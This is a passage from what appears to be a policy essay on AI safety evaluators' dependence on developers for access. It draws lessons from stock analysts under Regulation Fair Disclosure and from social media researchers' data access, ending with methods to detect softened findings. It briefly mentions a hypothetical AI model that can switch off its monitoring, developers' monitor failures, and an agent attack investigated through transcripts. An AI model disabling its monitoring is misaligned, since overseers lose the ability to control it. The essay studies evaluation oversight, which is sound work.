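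This calculation covers only the first pressure. The Commission also wants a stronger European AI industry, and it negotiates over trade with the American government, whose own centre is tasked with resisting foreign regulation. Officials might therefore hesitate over harsh findings about the French developer Mistral, to protect European industry, or about OpenAI, to protect the trade talks. Even with legal powers, the Commission cannot make employees volunteer what they know, and a company can answer slowly or go to court.

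By early December 2026, the Office had published very little about its use of these powers. It had held them for only about four months, and a regulator preparing a case has good reason to keep quiet. But the right to examine a model does not oblige the Office to tell the public about it, and the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets they obtain. An evaluator with guaranteed access could still tell the public less than METR does when it publishes a redacted report with a note on what the company removed.

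## Stock analysts and the ban on selective disclosure

In 2000, American regulators faced a similar problem with stock analysts, who depended on company managers for private information. The regulators adopted a rule requiring a company that tells an analyst something important to tell the public too. The rule did not give analysts a right to private information, unlike the AI Act, which gives the EU AI Office such a right. Economists later checked thousands of analysts' forecasts from before and after the rule against the earnings that companies eventually reported. Nobody has comparable statistical evidence for AI evaluators.

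### How managers rewarded favourable analysts

The analysts in these studies work for brokerage firms, where they forecast companies' earnings and advise clients to buy, hold or sell shares. Companies publish their accounts, but a finance director can tell an analyst weeks before the accounts appear that sales are weak. In the 1990s many companies gave such warnings to chosen analysts and large investors. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, many people thought a 1983 Supreme Court decision protected companies that did this from insider trading law.

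Managers could also cut off an analyst who wrote something they disliked. Dawn Matsumoto, an accounting researcher, listed their methods in the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Managers could bar analysts from meetings, cancel appointments, ignore phone calls or refuse to answer their questions on conference calls. Most of these have innocent explanations, as do the slow replies and short testing windows that AI evaluators describe.

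In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the new rule, the SEC said it feared that managers would use information as "a commodity" to win favour, and that analysts "may feel pressured to report favorably about a company or otherwise slant their analysis" to keep their access. It was also concerned by reports that companies had excluded analysts who published negative views from calls and meetings.

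Some critics of the proposal said the evidence was limited and anecdotal. The SEC conceded that it could not measure the problem precisely, because selective disclosure, like insider trading, happens out of public view. It relied on press reports, surveys of company staff and its own experience. It also had nearly 6,000 comment letters, mostly from individual investors who wanted the rule. In 2000 the SEC considered this evidence sufficient to act. The evidence that access dependence affects AI evaluators is of a similar kind.

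### What Regulation Fair Disclosure requires

Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect on 23 October 2000. It applies when a company, or someone acting for it, gives material non-public information to people who are likely to trade on it or advise others to trade.

The ban applies only if the speaker is a senior official, or an employee or agent who regularly deals with investment professionals or shareholders. A junior engineer who talks to an analyst at a party is not covered, but a senior official who told the engineer to disclose the information would be responsible. Foreign companies are generally exempt.

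The ban applies only to disclosures made to brokers, investment advisers, investment funds, people associated with any of these, and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. It therefore covers disclosures to analysts at brokerage firms, but not to journalists, customers, suppliers or government agencies.

Information is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to buy or sell. The SEC declined to write a complete list, but it told companies to take particular care with earnings, mergers, new products, changes of management and bankruptcy. A manager who privately tells an analyst that earnings will match existing forecasts has probably broken the rule, because confirming a forecast also gives the analyst information. A manager may give an analyst a minor detail, even if the analyst combines it with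 other facts to reach an important conclusion, but may not disclose an important fact in pieces that each look minor.

The deadline for publication depends on what the speaker knew. A disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and non-public. The company must publish the information at the same time as an intentional disclosure. After an accidental one, it must publish as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 24 hours or the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later. This period starts once a senior official has found out about the disclosure and realises, or recklessly fails to realise, that it revealed something both material and non-public. If that happens after trading closes on a Friday, the company has until the market opens on Monday. It can publish through an official filing,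 a widely distributed press release or a call that the public can join.

The rule does not cover disclosures to lawyers, accountants and others who owe the company a duty of trust, or to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. As adopted in 2000, it also exempted disclosures to credit rating agencies if they used the information only to produce ratings and published those ratings.

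Opponents had warned that nervous companies would stop talking to outsiders. The SEC responded by narrowing the rule. A breach does not by itself allow investors to sue the company for fraud, and the SEC can punish an honest mistake about what is material only if it was reckless.

The rule does not require a company to speak to every analyst. A manager can still ignore a critic's calls and have long conversations with a supporter, as long as the manager tells the supporter nothing material that the public does not know.

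### How a biased forecast can be more accurate

Analysts may have had a respectable reason to please managers. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, proposed that they accept some optimism in their forecasts because it improves their access to management, and access makes their forecasts more accurate. The model measures accuracy by the expected squared error:

expected squared error = b² + s²(b)

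Here b is the bias, the average amount by which the analyst's forecasts are too high. The variance s²(b) measures how widely the forecast errors scatter around b. It falls as b rises because managers share more information with friendlier analysts.

Suppose an analyst forecasts a company's earnings per share, in cents. The numbers are invented:

| Bias (b) | b² | Remaining variance, s²(b) | Expected squared error |
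|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 29 |

An analyst who adds 2 cents of optimism to a forecast has a smaller expected squared error than an unbiased analyst, 20 rather than 25. The first cent adds 1 to the error and removes 5 by improving access. The third cent adds 5 and removes only 2, so the error is smallest at two cents. Because the square of a small bias is very small, some bias reduces the error whenever managers give noticeably better access in return for slight flattery.

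Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts were consistent with the model, including its prediction that bias varies with the characteristics of analysts and companies. Basu and Markov (2003), in *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, questioned the use of squared errors in studies of analysts and argued that an analyst's loss grows in direct proportion to the size of the error. In the invented example, the forecast with 2 cents of bias is still better by this measure. If the errors follow a bell curve, it misses by about 3.6 cents on average, compared with about 4.0 cents for the unbiased forecast.

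Lim's model offers the best defence of slightly softened criticism. Clients of the biased analyst get a better forecast, and those who know about the bias can improve it further by subtracting 2 cents. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator that softens its reports slightly and keeps its access to a developer might inform the public better than a blunt evaluator with no access.

The defence is weaker for safety findings. In the model, a forecast that is 2 cents too high is as bad as one that is 2 cents too low, whereas understating a danger is usually worse than overstating it. Readers also cannot correct for an omitted finding the way a client can subtract a known bias from a forecast.

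### Evidence from before the rule

If managers rewarded favourable analysts with information, those analysts' forecasts should have become more accurate. Chen and Matsumoto (2006) tested this in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* by comparing each analyst's accuracy with other analysts' accuracy before and after a new recommendation. Their data covered roughly 20,000 recommendations between September 1993 and June 2002.

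Chen and Matsumoto found that, before Regulation Fair Disclosure, analysts who upgraded a company's shares gained more relative accuracy than those who downgraded them. They found no such difference after the rule, which suggests that it removed at least part of the reward for upgrading. But their data cover about seven years before the rule and only 20 months after it, so a smaller effect could have continued undetected.

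Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, examined which kind of bias managers rewarded. They used forecasts from January 1983 to June 2000, with up to 228,904 observations, each covering one analyst, one company and one year. They sorted analysts by whether their first and last forecasts for the year were above the earnings the company eventually reported.

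Analysts benefited from making optimistic forecasts early and pessimistic ones late. Suppose a company will earn $1.00 per share. An analyst's forecast of $1.10 early in the year supports the share price. If the analyst then cuts the forecast to $0.98, the company beats it, which tends to raise the price again. That rise helps executives, who can often sell their own shares only after the results are out.

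Ke and Yu scored each analyst's last forecast from 0 to 100 against those of other analysts following the same company. Analysts with the favoured pattern scored about 6.5 points higher than the rest, after adjustments for experience and other factors. The average company in the data had about 21 analysts, which makes each place in the ranking worth 5 points, so this is a modest advantage of little more than one place.

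The favoured analysts were also more likely to keep their jobs. About 15% of analysts lost their jobs in a given year, as Ke and Yu define job loss. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the favoured pattern reduced this risk by about 1 percentage point, or by about 1.5 points where executives were selling many shares and earnings were hard to predict. A similar increase in accuracy reduced it by about 3.9 points. Employers therefore seem to have rewarded accuracy more than bias, although some of the accuracy may have come from the access that analysts gained through bias.

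These results have other possible explanations. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they moved to a smaller broker or disappeared from the database, but some of them may have left for better jobs. Forecasts that started above the true figure and ended below it may also have ended close to it because they crossed it, without any help from managers. However, forecasts that started too low and ended too high crossed the true figure too, and they were less accurate than those that started too high and ended too low.

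Analysts who stayed optimistic all year were less accurate than other analysts, so managers do not appear to have rewarded them with access. This doesn't fit a simple version of Lim's model in which more optimism always brings more access. The timing of optimism mattered to managers, and it may also matter to AI developers, who have the most reason to care about what an evaluator writes in the week of a launch.

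### Managers still chose whom to see

After October 2000, managers could no longer legally reward a friendly analyst with a private hint about earnings, but they could still let that analyst ask questions on earnings calls. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts of calls from 2002 to 2005. Everyone on a call can hear the answers, but an answer is worth most to the analyst who asked the question, because it fits what that analyst already knows.

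Mayew found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Among analysts who downgraded a company, only those without prestige participated less afterwards. This supports the suspicion that developers' good treatment of METR after its critical reports is weak evidence of how they would treat smaller evaluators, which they can drop more quietly.

A company could avoid most difficult questions by calling on friendly analysts. *Playing Favorites*, a paper by Cohen, Lou and Malloy, describes an April 2007 call by Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. Eleven analysts followed the company, but it let only a few take part, and they joked with the chief executive and asked hardly any difficult questions. In a larger sample, the paper found that companies that called on optimistic analysts tended to perform worse afterwards, so managers may have been avoiding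 questions about bad news they already expected.

Transcripts do not show who asked to speak and was ignored. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) found evidence that both managers' choices and analysts' own choices affected how often analysts from ethnic minorities took part in earnings calls. Some critics on the calls Mayew studied may have had no question to ask.

The clearest evidence of a deliberate penalty comes from inside one company. *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts* (Soltes, 2013) uses records, provided by a large American company, of its executives' private contacts with analysts from November 2010 to October 2011. Of the 75 contacts, 85% were by phone, and an exhaustive search of public sources would have found only 21%.

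The company had an internal policy that its managers would not travel or attend investor events with analysts who rated its shares unfavourably. No analyst gave an unfavourable rating that year. About 80% of the ratings were "buy" or "strong buy", and the rest were neutral. Soltes suggests that some analysts may have raised their ratings to neutral to avoid the penalty. The company may also have deserved its good ratings, but the case shows that a threat can exist even when no analyst is visibly punished.

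Soltes compared these analysts' forecasts before and after each private contact with managers and found no statistically significant improvement overall. Analysts who updated a forecast within a week reduced their average error from 4.0% to 3.4%. The lack of a significant overall improvement suggests that the rule was working as intended and managers were not giving away important secrets. Analysts also wanted access so that they could arrange meetings between clients and managers, which research directors at four brokers told Soltes had become a central part of the job. Regulation Fair Disclosure does not remove this reason to seek access, because a meeting with a chief executive is not information that a company can publish.

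Studies of more companies found that access still improved analysts' work. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) examined brokers that host investor conferences. When a broker had hosted a company, the broker's analysts forecast that company's earnings more accurately, and their recommendation changes moved its share price more. The company Soltes studied may have been unusually careful, or its phone calls may have conveyed less than conference meetings do.

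Access could also help an analyst find work. *It's Showtime* (2015) followed analysts who lost their jobs because their brokerage firms closed. Those who had been called on early in conference calls found new jobs faster. They also had larger gaps between their recommendations and their forecasts, which can be a sign of strategic bias.

Researchers have also surveyed analysts about this pressure, but apparently not AI evaluators. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) sent 3,341 analysts questions about how useful their contact with managers was and what happened after they published unfavourable forecasts or recommendations. Soltes cites the survey to support the view that private contact can still give analysts better information.

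### Investment banking as another source of bias

Many analysts worked for banks that earned fees by helping the same companies issue shares and debt. A harsh report could therefore cost the analyst's employer money even if managers withheld no information. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, measured this conflict from breakdowns of employers' revenue. They found that recommendations were more favourable where the conflict was larger, and that the bias from investment banking was especially strong during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. Much of the evidence on access before the rule comes from the same years.

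Ke and Yu tested whether banking fees explained the effect by looking separately at brokers without an investment banking business. The favoured pattern helped analysts there too, so the fees cannot explain the whole effect, though Ke and Yu accept that they may explain part of it at brokers that have one.

Banking fees can explain why an analyst is too optimistic, but they do not directly explain why optimism would lead to more accurate forecasts. However, at the company that Soltes studied, analysts whose employer had helped the company raise money had a 41% chance of private contact in a given month, compared with 13% for other analysts. A banking relationship might therefore have produced both the favourable rating and the information.

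The effect of Regulation Fair Disclosure is harder to measure because regulators also reached the Global Settlement with large investment banks in 2003, over conflicts of interest in their research. In *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, Chen and Palmon found that analysts responded more even-handedly to good and bad news after the two reforms, but either reform could have caused this. Chen and Matsumoto's data end in June 2002, so the settlement cannot have caused the change they found. The collapse in technology shares might have contributed, since it began in the year the regulation took effect.

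### How far the comparison holds for AI evaluators

Regulation Fair Disclosure weakened managers' power over analysts by making valuable information public. Companies can give earnings figures to every investor without causing harm, but an AI developer cannot safely publish a model that doesn't refuse requests or a working method for getting past DNA synthesis screening. Publishing a new training method would also help its competitors. Evaluators therefore need private access to these things.

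Developers could publish some of what they now give evaluators privately, such as their thresholds for dangerous capabilities or how many times their monitors failed. Evaluators would not need to please a developer to get information that anyone could read. Giving all qualified evaluators equal access would be a different remedy, since it would spread the information without making it public.

Copying the American rule word for word would change little for AI evaluators, because the rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, and most evaluators with deep access have signed such an agreement. They resemble the credit rating agencies that the 2000 rule exempted, which received confidential information and published only a judgement. The SEC exempted the agencies partly because it knew of no selective disclosure involving them. But the SEC was concerned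 with unfair trading, and an agency that keeps a company's secrets can still rate it too generously.

Losing access would also hurt an evaluator more than an analyst. Of the 27 analysts who issued forecasts for the company Soltes studied, 11 had no private contact with its managers that year. They could work from the accounts and public calls, but an evaluator without access to an unreleased model cannot test it. The analysts covering that company followed 17.5 companies each on average, so one hostile management threatened only a small part of their work. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so each one's goodwill is more valuable in the model of an evaluator's choice described earlier.

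Payment is less of a problem for nonprofits such as METR, which does not earn fees from developers in the way that banks did from the companies their analysts covered. The evidence on stock analysts may therefore overstate the total pressure on such evaluators. However, the evidence on the effect of access alone may understate that pressure, because these evaluators have fewer alternatives than analysts did.

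Economists could detect bias in analysts' forecasts because every company eventually reported its earnings. If an analyst forecast $1.10 and the company earned $1.00, the error was 10 cents, whatever the analyst's motives. AI evaluators' conclusions about a developer's safeguards can rarely be checked this way. A safeguard that an evaluator overrated may go years without failing because nothing challenges it.

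## Social media researchers and data controlled by platforms

Academics who study social media resemble AI evaluators more closely than stock analysts do. They want to know whether a platform spreads false claims or harms teenagers, and much of the evidence is in the company's databases. Unlike a stock analyst's forecast, a claim that a platform made voters angrier can't be checked against a later figure. In the European Union, access to such data used to depend on platforms' voluntary initiatives, which limited what researchers could study, according to the *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator now decides many requests for data under a law that replaced those initiatives.

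### How platforms cut off or weakened research

On 3 August 2021 Facebook announced that it had disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had criticised it. Their project, the Ad Observatory, studied political advertising with a browser extension that recorded which political ads volunteers saw and how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook provided no equivalent information, and the researchers had shown that it sometimes failed to label political ads. Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021) quotes the company as saying that the project had collected data by unauthorised means. Facebook said the extension evaded its detection systems and gathered usernames and links to people's profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*.

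Others rejected this explanation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the project's handling of privacy, and its chief security officer wrote that Facebook's claims "simply do not hold water", as quoted in The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021). Facebook also said it was complying with Federal Trade Commission rules, but the commission, the American consumer protection agency, denied this, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory*. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said the ban came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. In a statement that Flux (2021) quoted, she added that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had lost the data they received through the project.

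Facebook's ban is closer to retaliation than any known case involving an AI developer. The timing is suspicious and the official reason was weak, although Facebook may have been preparing the ban before it heard about the new study. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that the ban forced them to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation and Facebook's role in the Capitol riot.

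The Ad Observatory got its data from volunteers, but Facebook could still interrupt the work by closing the researchers' accounts. Anyone who tests a public AI model through an ordinary account runs the same risk, so some researchers want safe harbours (promises or laws that protect good-faith testing from bans and lawsuits).

Platforms have also withdrawn data from everyone at once. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). These decisions made critical research harder, but because they applied to everyone, they are poor evidence that the companies wanted to punish a critic. X continued to sell access, and the level it offered to approved researchers was one that anyone could buy for at least $5,000 a month. Boutopoulou, who leads work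 on data access for a British taskforce, points out that governments are now pressing platforms to adopt protections for teenagers while outsiders have less data for checking whether the protections work.

Defective data can do more harm than a refusal because the researcher may not notice the defect. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research tool as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that the procedures of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

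Suppose a search tool should return 1,000 posts about an election, 100 of them false. If the tool omits 60 of the false posts and nothing else, the researcher finds 40 false posts among 940 and reports a rate of about 4% instead of the true 10%. An ordinary software fault could cause this error, and the researcher would have no reason to suspect it. METR found a similar gap in the Hugging Face logs only because it could compare the agents' transcripts with a separate record of their messages.

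Researchers also risk being sued. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) write that X has been the most aggressive company in suing researchers over data access. They add that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that examines automated systems, in 2021. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, so he is not a neutral source. Marsh and Seiling also report that researchers worry that signing a platform's terms to get official access may increase their legal liability for scraping the platform, which means automatically collecting data from its public pages. Accepting a company's data could therefore make it riskier to check that data independently.

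### The 2020 election study

Meta tried a more cooperative arrangement for the 2020 American election, in which its own researchers worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. In some experiments, consenting users stopped using the platforms for a time. In others, they saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm, or saw no reshared posts. The team combined the results with repeated surveys and added a sixth round after the Capitol attack.

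Most of what outsiders know about the collaboration comes from Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who served as its independent observer. He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. His account shows how the two sides divided control:

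| Matter | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Experiments | Controlled the research design | Decided which changes to its platforms it would allow |
| Data on individual users | Could check the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses | Held the raw data |
| Methods and interpretation | Had the final say, with an academic as lead author of each paper | Could advise and disagree |
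| Privacy and legal objections | Had to accept a refusal | Could refuse |
| Publicity | Hired their own press team | Issued its own statements |

The academics could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, as other academics have done. They gave up this access to stay financially independent of the company. They also pre-registered their studies by filing the designs in advance, which stopped either side from choosing a more convenient analysis after seeing the results.

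Under another rule, Meta's managers did not see the results until a few weeks before publication, so they had little chance to press for changes while the academics were writing. OpenAI, by contrast, received six versions of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. But withholding results from a company also delays its repairs. Wagner thought the first papers had taken so long that Meta was less likely to change its platforms before the 2024 election. If an evaluator finds that an AI model can switch off its monitoring, the developer needs to know that week.

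### "Independence by permission"

The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The changes to people's feeds did not reduce political polarisation, and removing reshared posts reduced users' political knowledge. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Munger counted the word "independent" 18 times in Meta's press release.

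In an article also published in *Science*, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but said the project was not a model for future collaborations because it had produced "independence by permission". He objected that the academics could work freely only on what Meta let them do. He did not report that Meta had suppressed any findings.

Wagner gave Hendrix several examples. Some academics wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta refused. Researchers on one paper wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta would not provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them said it was a pity they had lacked such data. A Meta researcher replied that it would have been possible, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.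 Outsiders can't ask precise questions about data they don't know a company records, and former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer such questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

Meta also influenced which papers came first. The project planned 17, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed, and there were good scientific reasons to do so, since the experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal. Much of the early press coverage suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. Wagner expected some of the remaining papers to be less flattering. The project was still producing work in May 2025, when Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) issued a paper with many authors from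 both sides. By then more than four years had passed since the election, and later papers were unlikely to attract as much attention as the first four. A company can therefore benefit from the order of publication even if every paper is eventually published unaltered.

The academics did resist Meta on publicity. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, had prepared a statement saying the studies added to evidence that key features of the platforms did not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Meta wanted to release it before the papers but waited after the academics' two leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, objected strongly. Wagner thought parts of the statement went beyond the evidence, and that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause. The journal also disagreed with Clegg's interpretation.

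Several of the academics were longtime critics of Meta, which could have chosen a friendlier team. But Meta drew them from scholars already connected with Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data, so it had arguably vetted them in advance. Some participants shared Wagner's reservations. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reported that people involved in the project praised the access but warned against basing future work on the same model.

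The experiments had scientific limits too. They lasted about three months, during an election, when opinions may be especially hard to change. They also compared the altered feeds with Meta's usual feed, which Meta controlled, and an academic without the raw data would have to rely on the company to know whether that feed had stayed the same. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they have to trust a developer's assurance that customers will get the same version of a model they were given to test.

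### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act legally requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers, rather than leaving access to the companies' permission. It gives researchers two ways to get data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children.

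Article 40(12), in force since 2023, lets researchers apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see on the site, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data, such as which posts a user saw or the results of the company's own experiments. That route opened in late October 2025, when a delegated act (a more detailed EU regulation) set out the procedure.

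Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for the second route. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- show that they need the data, for the period requested
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
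- publish their results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether to approve a researcher's application for data. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher based elsewhere may apply through their home regulator, but its assessment does not bind the Irish one. If the application succeeds, the deciding regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.

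The company can't refuse outright. Under the Act it may ask the regulator to amend the request only if it does not have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The law firm Matheson, writing on Mondaq, notes that a dispute may go to mediation, that a platform can challenge a request under Irish law, and that researchers can lose access at any time if they break the terms of access.

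The important change for access dependence is that a regulator now decides who gets a platform's internal data. A professor who publishes a harsh paper about TikTok applies next time to a regulator whose reputation the paper did not touch, so the criticism should do little to hurt the professor's chances. The company still handles requests for public data, however, and can obstruct a critic there.

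### How the applications have fared

X obstructed almost all researchers who applied for its data. The European Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, €40 million of it for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh and Seiling examined the decision and found that X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months after the duty took effect, and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. The company named only three employees who assessed requests, all part-time. It sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application because of a different one.

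The Commission also settled several disputes about the law. Platforms must provide public data free of charge and cannot reject researchers merely because they live outside the EU or have no university post. They cannot use their terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data. Marsh and Seiling think it is still unclear how a researcher should challenge a platform's unfair refusal.

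About three quarters of researchers' applications for data from X fail, while TikTok approves about three quarters of those it receives, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns, an Australia-based media scholar. Approval does not guarantee good data, since the Commission considered the data from TikTok and other companies often partial or unreliable. Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* reported that Meta believed its tools already complied and that TikTok saw a conflict between researcher access and EU privacy law.

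In November 2026, as part of its case against Meta, the Commission made binding the company's commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It also closed two other parts of the case, which the newspaper did not identify. The commitments do not cover researchers' access to data.

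Access to internal data has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by 19 May. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said regulators had approved no applications by mid-September. She said regulators put applicants through several rounds of questions before considering approval, and that researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each.

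On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed on five of seven counts. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, since it had submitted documents in a language the regulator does not accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for the rejection, because they had treated the application like one for a research grant. They now advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

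The decision to reject this request was not TikTok's, so the rejection is not a sign of retaliation against critics. It does show that when the company no longer decides, researchers can go from depending on its goodwill to facing a burden of proof that even experienced researchers fail to meet. Small groups with no legal department would find it harder still.

Researchers also have to know what data to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller called the existing ones highly superficial. Good catalogues would have helped the academics who wanted network data from Meta, but researchers would still depend on the platforms to produce the data. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledged this at a meeting in Paris on 17 November 2026, reported in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.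 He recommended checking internal data against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents.

The Commission can fine companies, but it may also depend on their goodwill. It did not publish its full decision against X, which became public in January 2026 when a US House committee released it. The nonprofit EU DisinfoLab had asked for the document. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, writes that the Commission cited X's commercial interests and argued that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". Marsh and Seiling note that the Commission must eventually publish a version, after considering the rights of everyone named in it, so this was a delay and perhaps an ordinary legal precaution. But the Commission's argument is close to the one in METR's footnote about discouraging companies from sharing information, and a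 regulator that needs companies' documents for future cases has some reason to withhold its decisions.

### Which lessons apply to tests of AI models

The election study suggests that an AI evaluator can control every word of its report and still depend on the developer for its subject matter. Meta had no say over the academics' conclusions, but it influenced the questions, the data and the order of publication. Contracts that forbid a developer to edit findings don't prevent it from influencing those three things. OpenAI's limits on dates and questions in the Hugging Face investigation had a similar effect.

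Catalogues of internal data would also be useful in AI. With a list of the developer's incident records, monitoring systems and internal test results, an evaluator could ask for the right log and would depend less on an employee taking the risk of mentioning it. The European experience suggests that a regulator would have to check whether the list was complete.

The European timetable would be too slow for testing models before release. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, whereas a researcher may wait 80 working days for a regulator's first decision. A right to test unreleased models would require evaluators to be approved before a model is ready for testing. Slower procedures could still suit studies of incidents or of a company's internal monitoring.

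Privacy is a bigger obstacle for social media researchers than for AI evaluators. Platforms hold the messages, viewing habits and political opinions of people who never agreed to take part in research, and companies can cite privacy law when they refuse access. AI developers hold customers' conversations too, but evaluators can do much of their work without them, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic excludes customer data. In AI, information about training methods and dangerous abilities is harder to share. Platforms can often remove names or release only totals, but developers have no comparable way to make a model without safeguards harmless while keeping it useful for testing.

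AI evaluators have one large advantage over social media researchers. They can question a released model directly, whereas nobody outside Meta can test how a different feed would have affected users during the 2020 election. Outsiders can therefore find many faults in a public model even if its developer withholds its own test results, as long as the developer leaves their accounts open.

Losing access also threatens academics less. A professor whom Facebook shuts out keeps a salary and can study another platform. Younger academics are more exposed. An assistant professor led one of the slower papers in the election study and needed it to win a permanent post.

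Article 40 now covers one frontier developer. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search, more than three times the threshold. It has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include access for vetted researchers (Search Engine Journal, 2026). A university team could then ask for internal data on how ChatGPT answers voters or teenagers, and Coimisiún na Meán would decide whether OpenAI must supply it. The lawyers Vermeulen and Lemoine, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise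 the service. The duty concerns the risks of a service already in use in Europe, so it is unlikely to help METR or Apollo Research examine an unreleased OpenAI model.

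## How softened or withheld findings can be detected

A report of only minor problems may mean that the evaluator understated its findings or that the model has only minor problems. Outsiders can't tell which from the report alone, so to detect softening they need something to compare it with, such as an earlier draft, another evaluator's results or the model itself. They can check a stock analyst's forecast against the earnings the company later reports, but no such figure exists for an evaluator's report.

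No published study appears to have tested AI evaluation reports for softening. The nearest work measures how complete they are. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 on each of nine features. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, but only 0.15 for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all written by developers, gave any information on that point. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes gave none, though METR has disclosed more since. The study did not judge whether the reports' conclusions matched their evidence, so a softened report could have received the highest score.

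### Private drafts and published text

The most direct method is to compare an evaluator's first full draft with the published report. If the draft says a safeguard failed in 12 of 100 runs but the report mentions only "limitations", and no new evidence arrived in between, the evaluator probably softened the finding.

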